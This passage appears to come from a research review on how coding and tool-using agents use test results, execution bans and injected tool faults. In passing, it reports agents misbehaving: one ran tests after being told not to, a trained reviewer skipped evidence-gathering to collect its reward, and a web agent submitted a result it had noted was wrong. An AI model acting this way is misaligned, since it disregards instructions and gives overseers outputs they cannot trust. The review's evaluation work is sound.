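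The contrast was sharper for slides and academic figures, where typical faults are overlapping text and boxes that run off the page. One reviewer, a vision–language model, read a screenshot. The other received a report of exact positions and overlaps from the layout engine, the software that places each element on the page. Feedback based on the layout report cut the average number of defects from 1.25 to 0.33 per slide deck task and from 0.57 to 0.15 per figure. Feedback based on the screenshot increased defects in the slides, and probably in the figures too.

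The same kind of model was no better as a judge. Li and Shi showed it screenshots of 15 dense figures, and it rated 14 of them perfect, but measurement found only three without layout defects. They attribute the high ratings to the screenshots, which cut off anything outside the frame and make small overlaps hard to see. That is probably not the whole explanation, because one of the "perfect" figures had section titles printed on top of each other. The judge's checklist covered the required content, so the model may have passed broken layouts partly because nobody had asked it about layout.

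The layout engine both guided the revisions and scored them, and the harness kept the version with the best score, so some improvement was guaranteed. Li and Shi respond that the screenshot reviewer made the same score worse. This is a useful control but an unequal one, because the screenshot loop can't have kept its best-scoring version. If it had, its slides could not have ended up with more defects than the first drafts. No one has checked whether people prefer the revised slides, although a title that no longer overlaps another title is almost certainly an improvement.

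In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) ran one visible test for each of 15 HumanEval problems and kept the full suite hidden for scoring. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's first drafts passed all 15 visible tests, so the harness never asked for a revision and the wording of the feedback could make no difference. One of those drafts was wrong, but its visible test did not catch the error.

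### What a failure report should contain

A check that detects a fault can return anything from a bare verdict to an explanation of the cause. Even a bare verdict is useful, because with it the loop can stop once a program passes. *Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) tested revision loops on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. A general-purpose 3B model solved 46.7% of HumanEval problems in one draft and 57.3% with up to three revisions, each prompted by a failed test run. In a separate run, the loop continued even after a program had passed. The model broke 33 of the 76 programs that had been right at the start, and every extra round did more harm than good. Stopping when the test passed had prevented this by keeping the false alarm rate in the review formula at zero.

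Python's error messages also vary in how much information they give. A NameError identifies the undefined variable, while a failed assertion may show only that the output was wrong. McAndrews found that revision fixed 50–67% of NameErrors on HumanEval but only 4–24% of failed assertions, depending on the models used. Logic errors are also harder to fix whatever the message, so the messages can't explain the whole difference.

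Ray and Goyal controlled the feedback message directly. Their main experiment used 50 small text games, each with three rooms and a goal two steps away. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a program executed it. If the plan failed, the model could revise it, with four calls in total per game.

| Feedback after a failed plan | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The game's error message | 28% | 16% |
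| Position of the failed command and the command itself | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus up to 12 valid commands, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same, plus up to 12 valid commands, in labelled fields | 72% | 58% |

Nearly all the gain came from the list of valid commands. Structured fields did no better than prose. Adding the position of the failure had little effect, but the original error message already gave the number of the failed command, which the model could look up in its own plan. The list added information about the state of the game. For example, a plan to go east, open a chest and take a spork failed because the chest was already open. The list of valid commands included taking the spork from "type 4 chest", so the model could see where the spork was and what name the game used for the chest. When the goal is only two steps away, such a list may often contain the winning move.

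Extra attempts helped little without that information. Ray and Goyal doubled the limit from four calls to eight on a subset of 15 games. In the error-message version, Qwen still won four games and Llama two. With the full feedback, Qwen went from 11 wins to 12 and Llama from 9 to 11.

Location does help when the model can't simply read it off the error. Yao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, trained a small model on 10,504 buggy programs to predict which line contains the first bug. Its inputs include the probabilities that the original model gave to each piece of code, since models tend to be less confident where they make mistakes. Its top choice was right 67% of the time. The reviser then received the suspected line along with the results of the public tests, for up to five rounds, and hidden tests scored the final program. These are the results for GPT-4o mini on two sets of programming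 problems:

| The reviser reads | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first draft only) | 44.0% | 36.2% |
| Test results | 50.3% | 53.8% |
| Suspected line | 50.9% | 50.4% |
| Both | 54.9% | 58.5% |

A guess about the location helped about as much as the test results, and using both helped more than using either alone. The version without test results still used the tests to decide when to stop, so it also depended on execution.

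Yao and colleagues also let the model write ten revisions per round and used the public tests to choose among them. GPT-4o mini then scored 58.3% and 59.5% with test results alone, and 65.1% and 69.7% when it was also given the suspected line. Using the same tests to choose among ten independent drafts gave 63.4% and 62.0%, so the model did worse with up to 50 revisions based on test results alone than with ten independent drafts. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, the better method depended on the benchmark. A loop that combined test results with a written explanation of the code beat ten independent drafts on BigCodeBench, 65.9% to 62.6%, but lost to them on LiveCodeBench, 75.4% to 84.0%.

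In programming contests, the official judge usually returns only a verdict or a score, without the input that caused the failure. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter reviewer called Arbiter to give more detailed feedback. Arbiter reads the problem and a program, runs its own tests without seeing the official ones, and returns a verdict, a written diagnosis, and a short script that generates an input on which the program should fail. Two other models then revised faulty programs for 30 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. The table gives the average score out of 100 for the best of up to eight revisions on the easy, medium and hard problems, in that order.

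| The reviser reads | Qwen3.6-35B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Its previous program only | 93.6 / 59.8 / 16.6 | 89.6 / 81.6 / 28.5 |
| Official verdict and score | 98.1 / 64.7 / 17.4 | 94.3 / 86.0 / 35.5 |
| Arbiter's verdict and script | 92.5 / 65.9 / 13.4 | 96.8 / 84.1 / 35.8 |
| Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis | 100.0 / 69.0 / 20.1 | 95.4 / 89.2 / 39.1 |
| All three from Arbiter | 95.8 / 67.7 / 19.3 | 96.0 / 88.6 / 38.3 |

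Adding the official verdict improved results by 1 to 7 points over rereading the previous program alone. Arbiter's verdict with a diagnosis added another 1 to 4 points. Arbiter ran the program before writing the diagnosis, so the diagnosis is not a purely verbal review. The script was less useful than the diagnosis in most cases, perhaps because it produces a failing input without the correct output, leaving the reviser to work out what went wrong.

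Keeping the best of eight revisions hides the damage that revision can do. Qwen reread its previous program in each of eight rounds, and its last version scored 52.4 on the easy problems, down from 69.5 at the start. Its scores on the medium and hard problems also fell. Under the same conditions, GPT-OSS improved at all three levels, rising from 73.8 to 88.1 on the easy problems. Whether revision without new evidence helps evidently depends on the model.

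Deng and colleagues then ran tests on the six problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. GPT-OSS-120B had an expected score of 385.46 with Arbiter's feedback, above the gold-medal threshold of 361.12, and 334.6 with the official judge's feedback, below the threshold. The comparison is fair under contest rules because only queries to the judge use up submissions, but it isn't fair on computation because Arbiter is an agent that uses additional computation.

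A correct but slow program fails no tests, so feedback about its speed must come from another source. A profiler shows where a program spends its time but not what would be faster. *EFFIPAIR* (Hajizadeh and Jana, 2026) instead showed the model two of its own correct programs that were similar in structure but different in speed. Two rounds of this feedback improved efficiency by 0.3 to 6.4 points in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. In each combination, however, the feedback added less than the method had already gained over an ordinary single draft by writing three drafts and choosing the best.

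Sometimes only the user knows what is wrong with a response. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions of the same flawed response with and without the user's comment. On 1,000 naturalistic examples, a large model resolved the issue 70% of the time without the comment and 89% with it. A small model went from 26% to 53%. The score counts only the issue the user raised. Even so, the large model found most of the problems unaided and needed the comment in only about one case in five.

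### Good feedback that models fail to use

Even accurate feedback does not guarantee that a model will correct its mistake. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models near-ideal feedback. When a model answered incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini received the wrong answer, the correct answer and, if available, the full solution, then explained the mistake without revealing the correct answer. The model being tested then tried again, up to ten times.

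Richer feedback improved accuracy substantially. Llama 4 Maverick ended at 73.3% on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 46.6% when told only that its answers were wrong. But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback correctly. The best remained 15 to 25 points short on AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

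Models did not always use feedback, even when it was only whether their answer was correct. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that eliminated each rejected answer would be right by the fourth attempt, but Maverick reached only 85.9% after ten. Jiang and colleagues saw models return to the same one or two options on other multiple-choice sets too. This is an example of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an earlier attempt that is still in the context.

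Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 still made after ten attempts. Depending on the question set, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. That category covers both ignoring a correction and being unable to carry it out. No model scored above 20% on an artificial task that applied base-16 multiplication rules to ordinary numbers. On that task, a model could accept every correction and still get the arithmetic wrong.

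Models were no more resistant to feedback when they were confident, when the topic was familiar or when the solution took many steps, so none of these factors explained the failures. Different models also kept failing on different questions. Sampling 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed raised accuracy, which is consistent with anchoring being part of the cause, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

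### Training models to use results

In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness in Llama 3.1, which often resubmitted the same program after an error report. They used reinforcement learning to correct this. The model had three attempts at each contest problem and received the results of the public tests after each failure. Its reward was 1 if its final program passed all the tests, including private ones it was never shown, and −1 otherwise. Keeping some tests private prevented it from earning the reward by copying expected outputs from the feedback.

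The table compares three independent programs with up to three successive attempts that used the feedback, on the test problems of CodeContests.

| Model | Independent programs | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 24.3% |

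Before training, reading test results helped about as much as starting again. After training, it raised scores by 6 to 10 points. Training the 70B model on single attempts without feedback also improved its performance in the feedback loop, but only to 32.9%.

Gehring and colleagues tested whether the trained models used the content of the feedback by replacing it with error output from an unrelated problem. The models then repaired far fewer programs, so the content mattered. But the share of problems solved in at least one of ten runs fell only slightly. Some of the benefit of training therefore came from generating more varied programs, which helps regardless of what the feedback contains.

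This result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what models can do. Li and Shi's loop worked well with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 without further training. The method's successors include RefineRL (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to self-refinement in competitive programming. Researchers have since trained other parts of the loop.

Shen and colleagues trained their web agent to decide how long to keep acting. Allowing 30 steps per task from the start led to aimless clicking, and success on the WebVoyager benchmark fell from 55.8% to 45.2%. When they began with a limit of 10 steps and raised it during training, success rose to 64.8%. The agent learned to go back and search again, and wrote less reasoning per step as it took more steps. But it still didn't always use what it had observed. When asked for a software repository from 2022, it found one from 2021, noted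 that the date was wrong, and submitted it anyway.

Deng and colleagues trained the reviewer, and in their first attempt it learned to judge programs with little evidence. About 85% of the training programs were faulty. When the reward depended only on a correct verdict, the model's tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to fewer than one, and its accuracy on a separate validation set stayed between 56% and 58%. They then withheld three-quarters of the reward for a faulty program unless the model produced a valid input that broke it. Under that rule, training raised the share of faulty programs for which the model found such an input from 40.6% to 62.7%.

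## Experiments that remove execution or withhold its results

In Li and Shi's experiments, the coding loops that gained from test results were shown results from the same tests used to score them. A software repair agent normally gets only a bug report and the code, chooses or writes its own tests, and is scored on hidden ones. To find out what execution contributes under those conditions, some researchers have removed it from working agents, while others have kept the tests running but hidden their output from the model.

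### Repairing software without running it

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, first counted how often agents run tests when nobody restricts them. Across 7,745 public SWE-bench trajectories from four agents and twelve models, agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task, ranging from 2.0 for one agent with GPT-5.2 to 18.7 for another with Claude 4 Sonnet. Late runs passed more often than early ones, perhaps because the code was improving, or just because agents run early tests to reproduce the bug.

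Three agents then attempted 200 problems, half from SWE-bench Lite and half from SWE-bench Verified: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker open-weight model. Each agent tried every problem under each of five rules, for 3,000 attempts in total. One rule banned execution. The prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the libraries the project needs were missing. Two rules limited the agent to one or three test runs. Another allowed any number but warned that each run has a cost, and the last set no limit. The table shows how many problems out of 100 each agent solved.

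| Agent and problem set | Banned | One run | Three runs | Cost warning | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

For Claude Code and Codex, the two commercial agents, the ban on execution lowered the success rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points, or five attempts in 400. In 21 of the 400 paired attempts, the agent succeeded only with free execution, and in 16 it succeeded only under the ban. None of the differences between the two conditions was statistically significant. If we treat the pairs as independent, a rough 95% interval for the ban's effect runs from a gain of about two points to a loss of about four. A large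 loss on these problems is therefore unlikely, but a small one is quite possible.

The execution ban cut Claude Code's token use by 56% on Lite and 62% on Verified, and roughly halved its running time. Codex's token use fell by only 14% and 1%, because it ran far fewer tests to begin with.

The columns for one and three runs are less informative than they look, because the agents could ignore the budget. With a budget of one, Codex started about 1.2 test runs per problem, but Claude Code started more than six. OpenCode got its best results with this budget, and Lin and colleagues suggest that unlimited test output crowds its 65,000-token context. But on Lite, OpenCode started 12.9 test runs per problem with a budget of one and 10.7 with no limit, so less testing can't explain those results.

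### Why the agents lost so little

Execution can help an agent find the bug, correct a bad repair, or confirm a good one. The commercial agents seldom needed it to find the bug. On problems they failed both with and without execution, they still found a correct file in 85–91% of cases, and banning execution changed this rate by less than two percentage points. On problems they solved both ways, they edited at least one correct file more than 95% of the time with or without execution, but this is weaker evidence because a repair that passes usually has to change the right file.

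Claude Code tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 55% of the problems it solved under both rules. Only 80 of those 164 runs returned anything that pointed to the faulty code, such as a file path or a stack trace (a list of the function calls that led to an error). The rest ran into environment problems or produced output that didn't help locate the fault.

Many repairs also needed no correction, so tests could only confirm that the first edit was right. The commercial agents made a single edit and did not revise it in 54–66% of attempts, depending on the agent and whether it could run tests.

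The agents' own tests often failed to reveal a wrong repair. Among problems where an agent tested its repair but failed under both rules, at least one test run passed in 81% of cases for Claude Code and 100% for Codex. This measure is lenient, because the agent may also have seen tests fail. Still, an agent can build the same misunderstanding into both its repair and its tests, and running more tests of the same kind would do little to expose it.

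Lin and colleagues checked whether execution mattered more for complicated repairs, measured by the number of separate places the official fix changes. On Verified, Claude Code solved 79.0% of the simplest problems with free execution and 72.6% under the ban. Of the 13 most complicated problems, it solved three (23.1%) with free execution and six (46.2%) under the ban. This difference doesn't support the idea that harder bugs need more testing, but it's too small to support the opposite.

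### How far the result extends

Claude Code was asked not to run tests but could still do so, and it started almost 0.8 test runs per problem, about half of which produced a usable pass or fail. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified experiment with its test commands blocked. Claude Code solved 63 problems, compared with 67 when it could run tests freely. So the forbidden test runs don't explain why the loss was small, although the estimated losses for Claude Code on Verified are consistently three to five points, slightly larger than the headline average.

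Even under a strict ban, the agents could search the repository, read any file and run a line of ordinary Python. This report counts the results of those actions as execution feedback, and they supplied most of what the agents needed to know about the code. The experiment therefore compares agents that could run the project with agents that could only inspect it, and neither group had to plan entirely in words.

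Memorization is hard to rule out because developers have already resolved the issues in SWE-bench, so a model may have seen the fixes in training. Lin and colleagues compared each agent's repairs with and without execution and found that 24% were identical for Claude Code, 14% for OpenCode and 1% for Codex. Word-for-word recall is therefore an unlikely explanation for most successes. But a model could remember which function was at fault, or the general idea of the fix, and still write the fix differently each time.

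They also point out that the training data of OpenCode's model ends before the release of SWE-bench Verified. This is weak evidence that the model had not seen the fixes, because Verified is a selection from the older SWE-bench, whose fixes were already public. OpenCode also solved so few problems that execution had little chance to make a visible difference.

Another limitation is that Lin and colleagues used only bugs in Python projects, and took the first 100 from each list instead of a random sample. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found larger losses on more varied problems. It tested four strong models on SWE-bench Verified, a multilingual version, and the harder SWE-bench Pro, replacing each project's prepared environment with a bare Linux system that had the code but no test runner or project libraries. Success rates fell by 7.1 points on average and by 13.9 at worst.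 GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four, lost only three to four points on each benchmark.

Some of that loss may come from unfamiliar working conditions. Zeng and colleagues trained versions of a small model on trajectories from each kind of environment. The version trained on prepared environments lost 9.4 points in the bare one, while the version trained on the bare one lost 7.1. Practice without execution therefore helps, but most of the loss remains. Together, the two experiments suggest that strong agents can repair many bugs without running the project, though their scores fall by a few points and those of weaker models fall further.

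### Asking for more tests or fewer

Banning execution removes every kind of test at once, but *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) looked only at new test files that agents write for themselves. Models that solve similar numbers of problems differ greatly in how often they write these files. On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 2.4% and solved 71.8%, while Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them for 83.6% and solved 74.4%.

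They then changed the prompt, instructing two models that had written relatively few test files to write at least one and instructing two that had written many to write none. All four could still run the project's existing tests.

| Model | Instruction | Problems solved | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
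| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of problems solved was statistically significant. Writing more tests did not help, while writing fewer saved many tokens and may have slightly reduced accuracy. For Kimi, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2, and Chen and colleagues do not call the two conditions equivalent. The original runs came from public records, and some used other versions of the agent software, so the prompt may not account for every difference.

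GPT-5.2's total stayed the same with the new prompt because it solved 27 problems that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. When this many individual results change, small effects are hard to detect in any experiment that runs each condition once.

The contents of the test files also help explain the weak effect. Claude Opus 4.5's test files contained about 20 statements per problem that printed a value and only five that checked one. A printed value can show the model what the code does, but the model has to notice for itself when the value is wrong.

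### Retrying without seeing the failure

Small losses from removing execution raise the older question of whether a repair loop helps mainly because the agent gets another attempt, rather than because it learns from the failure. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, raised this objection and compared two conditions with equal numbers of programs. In one, the model wrote several drafts, read the error from each failed draft, explained it and wrote a repair. In the other, it only wrote more drafts.

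Repair brought only modest gains, which depended on how attempts were divided between drafts and repairs. On APPS, a set of programming problems of mixed difficulty, GPT-4 did about 5% better with ten drafts and one repair of each than with 20 independent drafts. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, it did about 3% worse than with 22 independent drafts. The repairs were mostly of little use if both drafts took a bad approach.

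GPT-4 repaired programs more often when it had better explanations of their faults. Olausson and colleagues had human programmers explain the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4 produced a working repair 52.6% of the time with these explanations, compared with 33.3% with its own. Of the 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's were obviously wrong, compared with seven of the programmers'. The failed tests were the same in both cases, so they gave GPT-4 enough evidence to do better than it did with its own explanations.

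Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the parts of a failure message more finely. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote programs for the 378 tasks in MBPP+, a version of the MBPP benchmark with many more tests. When a program failed, the model got up to eight more attempts under one of four conditions:

- Blind retry: the model sees only the original task.
- Bare failure notice: it also sees its failed program and a statement that the program is wrong.
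- Test output: it sees the failed program, the failing input, the expected value and the observed value.
- Test output with reflection: it sees the same material and must explain the failure before rewriting the program.

The table gives the share of tasks solved after at most eight retries. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, which are a model's adjustable numbers.

| Condition | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
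|---|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Blind retry | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Bare failure notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Test output with reflection | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The smallest model scored 12.2 points higher when it retried with test output than on its first draft, but it scored higher still with blind retry. Showing it the failed program lowered its score by 6.1 points relative to blind retry, and adding the test output recovered none of that loss. At 7B, the conditions did not differ significantly. Blind retry also used the fewest tokens at every size, while reflection used 5.5 times as many at 1.5B and 2.5 times as many at 7B.

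Verma attributes the harm to anchoring on the failed program, and measures anchoring by scoring how similar each program's text is to the one before. Identical programs score 1, and the score falls as they share less code. Showing the model its failed program raised the average score by 0.30 to 0.38. Between 33% and 68% of those retries were near-copies, with a score above 0.95, compared with 2–14% of blind retries. Reflection made the copying somewhat less common. The copying fits the finding by Jiang and colleagues that models return to answers they have been told were rejected.

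A high score can be appropriate, because the ideal repair for a program with one wrong character is almost a copy. But the accuracy results suggest that the copying was harmful and that these small models often kept programs that needed a different approach.

Adding two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt made no clear difference, so a longer prompt is probably not the cause. However, the harmful examples also differed from these in being incorrect and addressing the same task. Showing the model another model's failed program would test whether it matters which model wrote the code. Verma also repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-Coder, where the failure notice lowered the score by 13.8 points with the 1.3B model and 4.5 points with the 6.7B model.

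Models with better first drafts lost less. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, which lost the most, solved only 20.1% of tasks on its first attempt, while Qwen 7B solved 70.9% and lost just 1.9 points. The pattern rests on six configurations, two of which are the same model stored at different precision, but it makes sense because a strong model's failed program is more often nearly right and so a better starting point. The result is therefore good evidence about small models writing short functions but poor evidence about current agents. Starting over on a large repair would also discard the agent's correct work.

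Blind retry still relied on execution. After every attempt, the harness ran the tests that decided the final score, and it stopped as soon as a program passed. A task counted as solved if any of the nine programs was correct. Without those tests, the model would have had no reliable way to choose among its programs. Verma did not use the tests to diagnose failures but still used them to select a correct program. Olausson and colleagues likewise used the full set of tests to recognise a correct program in both conditions.

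### Judging code by reading it

A model that could tell whether code works by reading it could also select among candidate solutions. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) asked agents whether two fixes for the same bug would give the same test results. The agents could search the repository and read the tests, but they could not run the repository's code or the tests. They could only run small Python scripts of their own to check how the language behaves.

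With a plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 78.2% of 170 deliberately difficult pairs. A second prompt required it to state what each repair changes, trace each test through the code, and draw a conclusion from the traces. Accuracy rose to 88.8%, but the agent took almost three times as many steps. Bohnet and colleagues found a similar result in Blocksworld, where a procedure for checking each action helped far more than a request for criticism.

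One pair of repairs shows the benefit of tracing. Both were supposed to print the last two digits of a year in Django, a web framework. One called `format`, which looks like a standard Python function. With the plain prompt, the agent assumed that the standard function was being called and would work, so it judged the repairs equivalent. With the structured prompt, it looked up the name and found that the file defines its own `format`, which expects a date and would crash on a number.

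On 200 randomly chosen repairs, half of them correct, the structured prompt reached 93.0% accuracy in comparing an agent's repair with the official one, while the plain prompt reached 87.0%. The remaining errors came from incomplete traces, differences the agent noticed but wrongly dismissed, and outside libraries whose source code it could not read, where it guessed what a function did from its name.

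Zeng and colleagues trained a smaller model to score repairs in a similar way. The model writes two to four questions about a repair, searches the code for answers, and then estimates whether the repair is correct. Given one correct and one incorrect repair, it would score the correct one higher about 81% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 72% on a multilingual set. A 9-billion-parameter agent trained by reinforcement learning with these scores as rewards solved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified, against 62.4% for one trained with real test results. Training draws on thousands of scores, so it can probably tolerate errors that would matter to someone deciding whether to accept a single repair.

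Both of these judges had the official repair in front of them, except on the difficult pairs, where Ugare and Chandra compared two agents' repairs and supplied the official tests. An agent fixing a new bug has neither. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution*, tested code reading in that more realistic situation. Their system, DeskCheck, takes its name from the old practice of working through a program by hand:

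1. It traces likely paths through the code, using invented inputs, to find the cause of the bug.
2. It writes a repair, traces that in the same way, and corrects any mismatch with the expected result.
3. It lists the requirements in the bug report and traces the repair against each one.
4. It writes tests, runs them, and revises the repair if any fail.

On the 731 problems of SWE-bench Pro, DeskCheck raised the success rate from 54.7% to 65.3% for MiniMax-M3, from 53.1% to 59.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 42.8% to 51.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The extra cost averaged 14 cents per problem. These gains can't be attributed to tracing alone, because DeskCheck also divides the work into stages with separate contexts and draws up the list of requirements. It also didn't replace execution, since its last stage runs real tests.

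In one case, tracing found a bug when testing was impractical. A new function in Ansible, a tool for managing servers, had to raise an error if the main process called it. An ordinary agent wrote the wrong condition, spent 14 steps trying to set up the processes for a test, and submitted the repair untested. DeskCheck made the same mistake, but it traced the code in text, noticed that the function would never raise the error, and fixed the condition.

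### Three uses of execution

These results conflict less once we separate three things execution can do for an agent. It can select attempts by accepting or rejecting them, which doesn't require the model to read anything. It can show the model how an attempt went wrong. It can also supply facts missing from the prompt, such as what a customer's record contains or what result the user expects. A failing test with an expected value may do all three at once, but the experiments remove different combinations of them.

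| Comparison | What selects the final result | Test results the model can read | Effect of reading them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shi: loop or independent drafts | The scoring tests, in both | The scoring tests, in the loop only | About two more tasks solved out of 15 |
| Verma: test output or blind retry, at 1.5B | The scoring tests, in both | The scoring tests, with test output only | 6.1 points worse |
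| Lin and colleagues: free execution or a ban | The agent's own judgement, in both | Tests the agent chose, with free execution only | 1.25 points better |

Selecting attempts with a good test is very valuable. In Verma's experiment, it let the smallest model gain 18.3 points from blind retries alone. Lin and colleagues could not have removed a comparable benefit from their agents, because the agents never had the scoring tests. The agents had only tests they chose themselves, which faulty repairs often passed.

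The value of diagnosis depends on the model. Li and Shi's loop and Verma's test-output condition both showed a model the scoring tests' failures, but Claude Sonnet 4 could turn them into working programs, while the smallest Qwen model mostly copied its mistake. A strong model can also do much of the diagnosis by reading the repository's code, since it can often work out what the code would do. A ban on execution therefore does little harm to strong agents, which helps explain why weaker ones lost more in the bare environments.

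Missing facts are the hardest to replace. As in the version-comparison example, a careful reader of the code can work out what it returns, but not what the team wants it to return. A scoring test shows the intended result because its writer knew the requirement. Any loop that can read the scoring tests therefore has a large advantage, which an agent can't get from its own tests when it has only the bug report to write them from.

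Some facts about the program itself also can't be learned by reading its code. Lin and colleagues expect execution to be more useful for speeding up slow code, which requires measuring where the time goes, and for finding security flaws that appear only while a program runs. Their experiment on 200 bugs did not test either use.

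## Experiments with failing and misleading tools

The tools in the previous experiments worked, although their test results were sometimes poor guides. In everyday use, services time out, disappear, rename their parameters or return stale data. To study how agents cope, researchers use fault injection, which means causing a known failure at a known point in a task and recording what the agent does next. *AgentCheck* (2026) is a program that alters a single tool response, keeps all the others the same, and shows the developer the faulty run beside a clean one.

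Some injected faults are loud failures, in which the tool returns an explicit error such as a timeout message. Others are silent failures, in which the tool returns a plausible result that is wrong or incomplete.

### From noticing a fault to recovering from it

An agent that fails a task after a fault may have missed the fault, or may have noticed it and found no way around it. A success rate counts both the same way. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, therefore measured four things separately:

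- Noticing: the agent treats the tool's result as a problem. A language model judged this from the call, the result and what the agent wrote next, without knowing whether there was a fault.
- Replanning: the agent's next action differs from the one that failed.
- Recovering: the task ends in the same state that the same model reached in a separate run without a fault.
- Repeating: the agent calls the same tool at least three times in a row after the fault.

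The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that simulates services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. Six models attempted them with and without faults, for 1,920 trials in total. Three faults were loud: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The silent fault returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number 20–60% away from the true one or a list with an item missing.

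| Condition | Noticed a problem | Recovered | Repeated the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | – |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% |

Agents noticed a problem in 91.3% of trials across the three loud faults. The rate barely differed between faults, even though each calls for a different response, so agents seem to react to the error message itself.

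The 58.8% rate of reported problems for wrong values is less impressive given that agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials where the call had succeeded. If they would have objected that often whatever the tool returned, the wrong value itself prompted an objection in only about 44% of the remaining cases. False alarms also make the warnings hard to use. If one result in 20 were silently wrong, only about a tenth of the results that agents objected to would be wrong.

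Some of the missed faults may have been impossible to catch, because an agent can't find a wrong value by rereading if nothing in its context conflicts with it. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may contradict an injected error in time, too late, or never. A fuel level above the tank's capacity is clearly wrong, but a share price that is 20% too high may look normal.

The recovery rates need a baseline too, because two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery below that level. The result for wrong values is not very reassuring, because the measure checks only the state of the simulated services, not what the agent tells the user. An agent that reads a wrong account balance and reports it to the user has changed nothing in the account, so it can count as recovered.

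Noticing a fault did not clearly lead to recovery. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials where they noticed a problem and 55.7% of those where they didn't. Within each type of fault, noticing raised the odds of recovery by about half, but the effect was no longer significant once Kraishan also accounted for the model. Most repeated calls had different arguments, and agents made the identical call three times in a row in fewer than 2% of trials.

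The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same family. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference well within chance. Three pairs are too few for a general claim about reasoning models, and one of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. The measure may also undercount how often reasoning models notice faults, because it counted a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it. A reasoning model could spot a problem in its private thinking and change course without mentioning it, which would produce this combination of less noticing and more replanning.

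Kraishan also tried to improve detection by adding a line to the prompt that told the agent to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what it expected. In the one pair tested with this prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. An earlier study by Sun and colleagues had found that a short warning helped models catch silent errors, but those models only had to accept or reject a single output, whereas Kraishan's agents had to notice the error while carrying out a longer task.

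### Partial data and confident wrong answers

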